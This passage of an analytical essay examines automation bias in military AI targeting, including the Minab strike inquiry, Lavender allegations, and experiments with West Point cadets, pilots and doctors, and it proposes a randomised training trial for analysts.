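Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), published on 19 September, gives a harsher description of the investigation. Its summary cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. The summary does not name an outlet that interviewed those officials, and it is unclear who first published the phrase "cascade of preventable failures". Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and Iran has an obvious interest in the story, so the report is weak evidence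 by itself. The phrase fits the earlier American reporting, though, and one of CNN's sources had already said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Leaks to journalists are still not official findings, and the Pentagon could dispute any part of them.

### The hearing of 16 September

Three days earlier, witnesses had told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was apparently the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body with no power to write legislation.

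Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. They could explain why human approval of a target might mean little, but none of them represented the Pentagon or Central Command. Human Rights Watch had asked in March for a hearing on how US forces currently tell civilians from combatants, including what part AI plays. To learn this, Congress would need to question the officers who set the number of targets, and ask who was allowed to bypass the alerts and whether the software recorded each bypass.

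The witnesses' general point is still sound. Human approval at several levels did not stop the Minab strike, because the people approving it relied on the same wrong record, much as the Patriot crews had relied on matching screens.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The commission's record also includes Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the article, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong and used the system anyway.

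The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting has also disputed the first account. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) nevertheless calls Lavender the foremost targeting tool of the Gaza war and cites the newspaper's own finding that attacks there repeatedly and mistakenly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas. That finding does not show that Lavender chose those people as targets. The 20 seconds and the 10% are therefore allegations, but they are worth examining because any army with similar software could adopt the same practice.

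The 20 seconds is supposed to be the time one officer spent on one decision, unlike the 86 seconds in Iran. At that speed, an officer could check 1,000 names in under six hours. With an error rate of 10%, 100 of those names would be wrong. If ten of the 100 belonged to women, a check of the person's sex would catch those ten and miss the other 90.

Telling that officer to be more sceptical would not help much. Suppose the software marked a man because he used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. To discover the mistake, the officer would need to see why the software had marked the man and find evidence that did not come from the same phone. At ten minutes per name, checking 1,000 names would take about 167 hours, or ten hours' work for 17 officers. Training would start to matter once officers had the time and material to use it.

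Even then, the command would have to want the errors found. If it has decided that one wrong name in ten is acceptable, an officer who keeps asking for more evidence will look slow. A commander could instead require a second, independent source for every name, or limit the list to people with the strongest evidence against them. Both would reduce the number of targets, which is presumably why a command in a hurry might resist them.

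Better data links would probably have helped less with Lavender than at Minab. The Minab building was publicly known to be a school, and an analyst had already recorded the change. With Lavender, a man's membership in an armed group may be secret and open to argument, and two connected databases could repeat the same bad tip. The people checking the names would need more time and independent evidence.

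The Israeli army could support its version by publishing how many names its analysts rejected and why. If one name in ten was wrong and the analysts caught most of the errors, they would have rejected close to 100 of every 1,000 names. Officers who checked only that the target was a man would have rejected far fewer.

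## West Point cadets and the public: an experiment on following AI advice

In an experiment published in 2026, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. Mistakes are easier to count in an experiment than after a strike, because the researchers decide which advice is wrong. However, participants were not assigned to military training by the researchers, and the cadets were also much better at the task, so their schooling in AI may have had little to do with the result. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is probably far too high because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start.

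### Friend or enemy

The task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study run in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. Survey firms recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. The five easier rounds showed enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, while the harder ones could hide a feature completely.

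After most answers, an adviser called the aircraft friendly or enemy, and the person could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained;
- whether its advice was right.

That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, the person got no advice and could not change the answer.

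The advice was therefore right about half the time, no better than chance, even when the AI was described as "extensively tested." Participants had no way of knowing this.

Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people changed their answers after AI advice with how much they already knew about AI. They scored each person's knowledge from 0 to 1, using two quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news or at work, and experience with programming and AI applications. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest score change their answers in 20% of rounds with AI advice. The predicted rate rises to 25% for people who know a little and falls to 16% for those with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

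The curve shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to switch. An appendix has more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly during practice, about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most.

The fall in switching among experts is less certain than it looks. In the model, a score of *x* changes the logarithm of the odds of switching, compared with a score of zero, by

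1.289*x* − 1.547*x*².

This peaks at a score of about 0.42 and produces the 16% only at a score of 1. The highest score in the study's summary table is 0.86, at which the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the study had little data on experts.

Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. These people were overconfident about their ability at the task, whereas Horowitz and Kahn mean overconfidence about one's knowledge of AI. An armed force could easily have both problems, for instance an officer who overestimates his knowledge of AI after reading a few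 articles and an analyst who never doubts his own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI, and probably in other ways too, rather than teaching anyone about it. A little knowledge may therefore not be what made some of them more trusting. If it is, a one-hour introduction to AI could lead soldiers to rely on it more without judging it any better.

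### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the task to cadets in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The error counts cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%. Members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%.

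These percentages understate how often both groups made this error when the advice was wrong, because about half of the rounds came with correct advice, which could not lead to it. The researchers also estimated the error rate using only rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and members of the public 18.2% of the time (15.0 to 21.3%).

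The adjustment made little difference. Simply dividing the errors by half the rounds gives 7.8% and 18.0%.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser, human or AI, and in 4.6% with a poorly tested one. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, respectively. These rates are uncertain because a table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the difference. The contrast between well-tested and poorly tested advisers is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

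Calibrated reliance requires relying more on a well-tested system. In this experiment, though, the cadets were responding to a label, since the advisers described as well-tested were no more accurate than the others. Relying more on systems with that label would help in a real headquarters only if the label were true.

### Who counted as rejecting good advice

The number of rounds shows a problem with the 45% figure for algorithm aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

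The paper says that the researchers kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. That should have removed about half of them. If a person's first answer is right with probability *p*, and the advice is right half the time regardless, the chance that the two disagree is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½,

however good or bad the person is at the task.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
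| Easier rounds with AI advice (expected) | 524 | 1,560 |
| Those in which the AI contradicts the first answer (expected) | 262 | 780 |
| Rounds in the published analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds counted as following wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |

The published totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to have included rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed. If a cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly, the AI also called it friendly, and the cadet kept the answer, the round would count as a rejection of correct advice because the cadet did not switch.

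Another possible explanation is that the researchers kept only the disagreements but included the harder rounds by mistake, which would also give about 524. The adjusted estimates make this less likely because they use 870 easier rounds with wrong AI advice, and disagreements alone would supply only about 600 if people did as well as they had in practice.

The effect on the aversion rate is large. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they had already given the correct answer in about 199 of the 258, which left only 59 in which they could reject correct advice. The paper counts 229 rejections, so in at least 170 of them the cadet would have already agreed with the advice.

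Other researchers score agreement differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) compare three ways of scoring reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and none treats a right answer that matches right advice as under-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) avoids the problem by using only disagreements. Two of its measures are the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong and the share of wrong answers that they correct when the AI is right.

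Based on a rough estimate from the practice scores, cadets would have kept a right answer about 90% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, compared with about 65% for the public. Cadets started with more right answers and still gave up fewer of them, so their advantage is probably larger than the published percentages indicate.

The estimates for correct advice are much less certain. By these estimates, cadets accepted it in about half of the cases where they were initially wrong, and the public did so in about a fifth. But if cadets were right 85% of the time in the easier rounds instead of 77%, their share would rise to about three-quarters. The researchers could settle this by recounting only the rounds where participants initially disagreed with the AI.

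Until they do, the 45% is weak evidence for the paper's conclusions that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. The paper predicted that cadets would be less averse than the public and treated the equal rates as evidence against this. A recount might show that the prediction was right.

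### Did training make the difference?

The researchers think West Point's military and AI education probably helped, though they accept that they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline went further: *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The article also describes the errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the AI adviser only ever gave a one-line verdict on an aircraft.

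Skill at the task is the most obvious alternative explanation. The public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance with two possible answers. For someone who is guessing, following an AI that has reportedly been tested extensively is sensible, even if the advice is wrong. Some of what the paper calls automation bias may be people following the AI because they knew they could not tell the aircraft apart. In the larger survey, people who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

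The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But a score based on five aircraft is a poor measure of skill. Someone who guesses gets at least three of five right half the time, and someone who is right 77% of the time in the long run gets three or fewer right about a third of the time. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill. The scores may also partly reflect effort, since a person who clicks through a survey at random will do badly in practice and later change answers for no reason.

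The results with human advisers are the best evidence against an effect of AI education. Courses on AI should change how people treat advice from AI more than how they treat advice from colleagues. Yet cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. The gap between the groups was 5.6 percentage points for AI advice and 5.0 for human advice, so most of it was not specific to AI. The cadets may have been better at the task, or more used to making a decision and sticking to it. Military training could have taught them to stick to decisions, but that would be a reason to teach decision-making rather than AI.

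This comparison also makes the three years between the surveys less worrying. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. By the time the cadets took part in 2025, many of them had probably seen one state something false with complete confidence. The paper argues that the aircraft task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. This only partly answers the concern, because attitudes to AI could have changed even if the task had not. But if experience with chatbots had caused the difference between the groups, the cadets should have been warier of AI than of human analysts, and they were not.

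Knowledge of AI does not explain the result well either. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on the AI quiz, but in the adjusted estimates people who knew more about AI made no fewer errors. The cadets' average score on the combined AI index was 0.41, which the cadet paper interprets as a sign that they are further along the curve, towards sound judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, however, switching peaks at almost exactly that score, so the cadets should have been among the most trusting people in the study. This does not refute the cadet paper's view, because the two papers weight the index slightly differently and the peak comes earlier in the raw averages, at about 0.2. But it does show that the curve is of little use for predicting how a particular group will behave.

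The groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The public sample came from nine countries. 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but more sceptical about its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 27 points.

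Experiments can test the effect of training directly by training only some participants. West Point could also give the task to new cadets in their first summer and again two years later, and compare them with civilian students tested at the same times. If both groups improved equally, the academy's courses would explain little of the improvement.

Even a clear result at West Point might not apply to the rest of the armed forces. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant with no AI course but ten years of experience reading drone footage could do worse or much better than the cadets.

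### Officer cadets in Australia and soldiers in Israel

The paper calls its results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which is debatable because Australian researchers had tested 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe that experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet watched 12 video clips in which a person appeared near friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. The person might be carrying a rifle or only a camera. Some clips had labels that imitated recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

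Whether the labels were right, wrong or missing made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly. The cadets may have ignored the software altogether, because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong and they could see the person for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a task closer to real targeting. Researchers built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when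 many civilians were at risk and disappeared when the information was more detailed. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

West Point's cadets treated human and AI advisers almost the same. The Israelis did not, perhaps because the stakes differed. Misidentifying an aircraft in a picture has no consequences, whereas approving a strike means accepting deaths, even in a simulation. But neither a preference for human sources nor the effect of more detail shows that people can tell the software's good recommendations from its bad ones.

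The Israeli result also does not disprove the allegation that officers spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender generated. The participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they were not under pressure from a commander who wanted a thousand more targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limits.

The West Point experiment also does not test for errors of omission, because the AI always gave a verdict when it took part. Nor can it show any effect of long-term use, because the cadets took a median of only 12 minutes to finish the survey.

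## Experiments on training people to catch a machine's errors

The West Point study could not show whether training helps, because the researchers had not decided who received it. Most experiments that assigned training at random are small, and few involve soldiers. These experiments suggest that people can learn to catch a particular kind of error but do not get better at catching other kinds. General courses about AI look less promising. In a 2025 trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice.

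### Telling people what can go wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments with a simplified flight simulator. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. A computer aid announced when a gauge had entered its red zone or the plane had passed a waypoint, and told them which button to press. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right, so students could catch every error by checking them.

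In the first experiment, 40 of 80 students had the aid. It was silent during six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions. Even so, they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

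These students underestimated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although the report's text wrongly states the reverse, that the most trusting students made the fewest errors.

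The second experiment tested remedies on 144 students who all had the aid, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Trainers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, after trainers explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

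Only the explanation made a clear difference. Crews who had heard it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The reminder on the screen had no measurable effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka reports that the explanation worked better than both other kinds of training, but the published averages give good support only for its advantage over ordinary training. If each group had 32 crews, that gap of 1.25 errors has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.72 between the explanation and the order to check has a standard error of about 0.5 and could easily be due to chance. The order to check may also have helped a little without the experiment detecting it.

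The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives the student a reason to check a particular gauge. When the aid gives no instruction, the student has to keep scanning all the gauges while steering, and knowing the term "omission error" does not free up attention for that.

The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also tested adding a second person, which did not help either. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and each member of a pair could assume the other was watching. An army that requires two signatures on a target should expect something similar if the second officer is busy and sees the same screen.

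Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps the pilots already felt accountable, so being told again added little, and officers who approve strikes are probably more like the pilots than the students.

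According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but a short explanation cut commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment. That would be a very good result for a few minutes of teaching if it lasted, but the students took the test straight after the explanation, so nobody knows whether it did.

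### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Another approach is to let the software fail during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that tried this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings, each of which took a mouse click to see.

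All of the students were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the instructor used feedback to make sure they noticed. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system was in a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The groups were tiny (roughly eight out of ten students and two out of eleven), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

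When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as the other group had from the special training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than good experiences do. People can learn this way safely in a simulator, but in an air-defence battery the first failure may lead the crew to shoot down an airliner.

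On the last fault of the session, the aid did raise the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Everyone had seen the aid miss faults by then, but this had not made them doubt its diagnoses. The students who caught the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant readings earlier in the session, compared with 49% for those who did not.

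Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by members of the same group, that had the opposite result. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

So people seem to learn to distrust one function at a time. This is sensible, since a fault in one function doesn't mean the others are faulty, but it makes training harder to design. An analyst who has practised finding vehicles that the software overlooked may be no better at noticing a bus it has labelled as a missile launcher. The course would need examples of both errors, and of bad rankings and strike plans if the software produces those too. Instructors can only include the failures they know about, which is one more reason for testers to pass on their results, which the Army did not do with Patriot.

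About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, but they either misread the evidence or gave it less weight than the aid's diagnosis. More reminders to check would not have helped these students, but practice at interpreting the readings might have.

### Making people answer first

Designers can change when people see an AI's advice instead of changing what people know. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of showing AI advice to 199 people choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to ask for the advice, and others had to wait for it. All three designs are forms of "cognitive forcing", meaning they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests.

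People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a headquarters that judged its software by user satisfaction would probably remove the feature that helped people catch errors.

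An extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets also adds more than eight hours of work. That is manageable when staff have a week to review a list, but not in missile defence.

Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will stand by a good answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people take part in a simulated drone mission after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. After hearing a humanoid robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

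The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance.

If participants' first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others, they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, and those who changed their minds had been less confident beforehand. But so many more of their first answers were correct than wrong that the changes did far more harm than good.

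Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is right because the robot's advice had no basis. But the participants' trust was more reasonable given what they knew. They could no longer see the image, nobody told them how well the robot was performing, and someone who is unsure has reason to listen to a partner introduced as able to process imagery. If the robot had been right 95% of the time, they would have been wrong to keep so many of their own answers. The experiment shows how easily advice can sway people who have nothing to check it against, but it is much weaker evidence about an analyst who can reopen the image.

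### What people say about trust and what they do

Researchers often study soldiers' trust in AI through surveys. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, ran a survey experiment in which senior American officers rated their trust in hypothetical AI-enabled weapons whose features, such as human oversight, varied between descriptions. Such ratings can help predict which systems officers will accept, but they cannot show whether the officers would notice a wrong recommendation in practice, because the experiment did not give them any recommendations to check.

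Skitka's students had a low opinion of their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions, so recording people's choices before and after they receive advice is more informative than asking what they think of it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an invented war in which they had to choose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After their first choice, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

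Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). When the cadets explained their choices, some mentioned trust in their teammate, while others wrote about outcomes, the duty to protect people or their own values. When their adviser then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

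This dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets' changes were not errors. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, the before-and-after answers show how far each cadet moved, which a survey of trust would not. Similarly, a training course should not count as a success just because its graduates say they have become more sceptical.

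### Doctors with AI training

Medical researchers have recently produced more direct evidence about language models than the armed forces have. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

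Doctors offered sound chatbot advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed group's advice contained an error in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was roughly 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

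The trial does not show whether AI training works, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial does show that 20 hours of good general teaching does not make people safe from wrong advice, which is useful to know before an armed force relies on a much shorter course.

Knowing the subject helps more reliably, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence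 Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias at the higher level of specialist training, though it tested only 20 radiology residents. An army with limited training days might do better to spend some of them on reading imagery than on lectures about neural networks.

In one trial, doctors who already had AI training did better when they saw information about the AI's reliability alongside its recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 such doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher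 than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial gave doctors the overall accuracy figure and the lights together, so its results cannot show which of them worked. It was probably the lights, because they showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, and an overall accuracy figure cannot do that. The lights' value depends on the other models making different mistakes. In this trial the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so a second model had a good chance of spotting them. If three models had checked the Minab strike using the same outdated database, nothing in that data would have led them to show anything but green.

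### Why a warning can produce general distrust

An analyst might feel doubt about each recommendation on a scale from 0 to 10 and reject anything above 7. Wrong recommendations tend to cause more doubt than right ones, but the two overlap. A lecture on the dangers of AI carries no information about any particular recommendation, so the analyst can only respond by lowering the threshold, say to 6. The analyst then rejects more wrong recommendations, but also more right ones.

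Teaching the analyst that the software confuses snow-covered lorries with launchers increases doubt only about pictures of such lorries.

Researchers describe the results with two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones they reject. If an analyst reviews 200 recommendations and 20 are wrong, researchers calculate the hit rate from those 20 and the false-alarm rate from the other 180.

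| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 10 of 20 | 18 of 180 |
| After a general warning | 70% | 22% | 14 of 20 | about 40 of 180 |
| After practice on the software's typical errors | 70% | 10% | 14 of 20 | 18 of 180 |

The analyst's discrimination (d′, here z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)) is about 1.3 both before training and after the warning. Practice raises it to about 1.8.

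Both courses raise the hit rate equally, but the warning adds more to the unit's workload. If every rejection leads to a 15-minute recheck, the unit spends 7 hours rechecking the analyst's rejections before training, 8 after the practice and 13½ after the warning.

Skitka's explanation showed that warnings can help. Her students could glance at gauges that were always right, so a warning that made them look could directly improve their decisions. Holbrook's participants had nothing to check, and a warning could only have made them more stubborn or more hesitant. Before an armed force pays for a course in scepticism, it should find out what a sceptical operator could check and whether there would be time to do so. Skitka's result is also incomplete, because the report does not give the number of correct instructions that the better-informed students ignored.

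### A trial for soldiers

None of these experiments tested trained soldiers on a realistic task with rare errors and then retested them months later. An army could run such a trial with software it already has.

One experiment would randomly divide analysts who are about to start using a target-recognition tool into three groups with equal training hours. The first would take the ordinary course. The second would take the same course with one hour replaced by a talk on automation bias. The third would practise on cases where the software was wrong, missed something, or was right but looked wrong, with feedback after each case. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would have to record their own judgement before seeing the software's, which would test forced reflection without needing more people.

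The test should resemble the analysts' ordinary work. Each analyst might review 200 recommendations with the original images available, spending three minutes each on half of them and 20 seconds each on the rest, for a total of about five and a half hours. Only four recommendations, or 2%, would be wrong. In the trials with doctors, half of the recommendations in the flawed groups were wrong, and people who see a mistake in every other case may be more alert than anyone would be after a week of correct answers. A few images should also contain vehicles that the software did not mark, since training has had so little effect on omission errors.

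Rare errors make the trial bigger. Suppose the army wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

wrong recommendations. At four per analyst, that looks like 42 analysts. But a careful person tends to catch several errors and a careless one to miss several, so four answers from one analyst carry less information than four answers from different people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to about 80 analysts per group. If a third of them have moved to other jobs by the time of the retest, the army should start with 120, or 360 in all. Comparing the fast and slow cases with the same precision would take more.

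The retest should come about six months later, after the analysts have used the software in their normal jobs. It should use new images and, ideally, a new version of the software with somewhat different errors. Analysts who had only memorised the old version's mistakes would then do worse than those who had developed a habit of checking.

The researchers would report hit rates, false-alarm rates, the number of unmarked vehicles found and time spent for every group on both occasions. They could also ask the analysts how much they trusted the software, mainly to see whether the answers predicted anything. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical uses unless, among other conditions, testing had shown that the AI helps people detect and respond to its errors. This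 trial would provide some of that evidence for one tool.

Its results could also change how the army spends its money. If practice raised the hit rate at first but the gain disappeared within six months, the army would need to pay for refresher sessions. If all three groups missed most errors when they had 20 seconds but caught them when they had three minutes, the army would do better to hire more analysts than to buy another course.

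## Teaching AI use across the armed forces

The Department of Defense gave about three million people access to chatbots in December 2025, before it had decided what users should know about them. Most of the training since then has been short and general, and has focused on getting useful work out of the software. Courses usually tell people to check the output, but few seem to give them wrong answers to practise on, although that kind of training has looked the most promising in experiments.

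### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, service members logged in to find a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI". People in one Army office wondered whether somebody had hacked their computers. The pop-up advertised GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for commercial chatbots, and Hegseth told everyone to start using the platform immediately.

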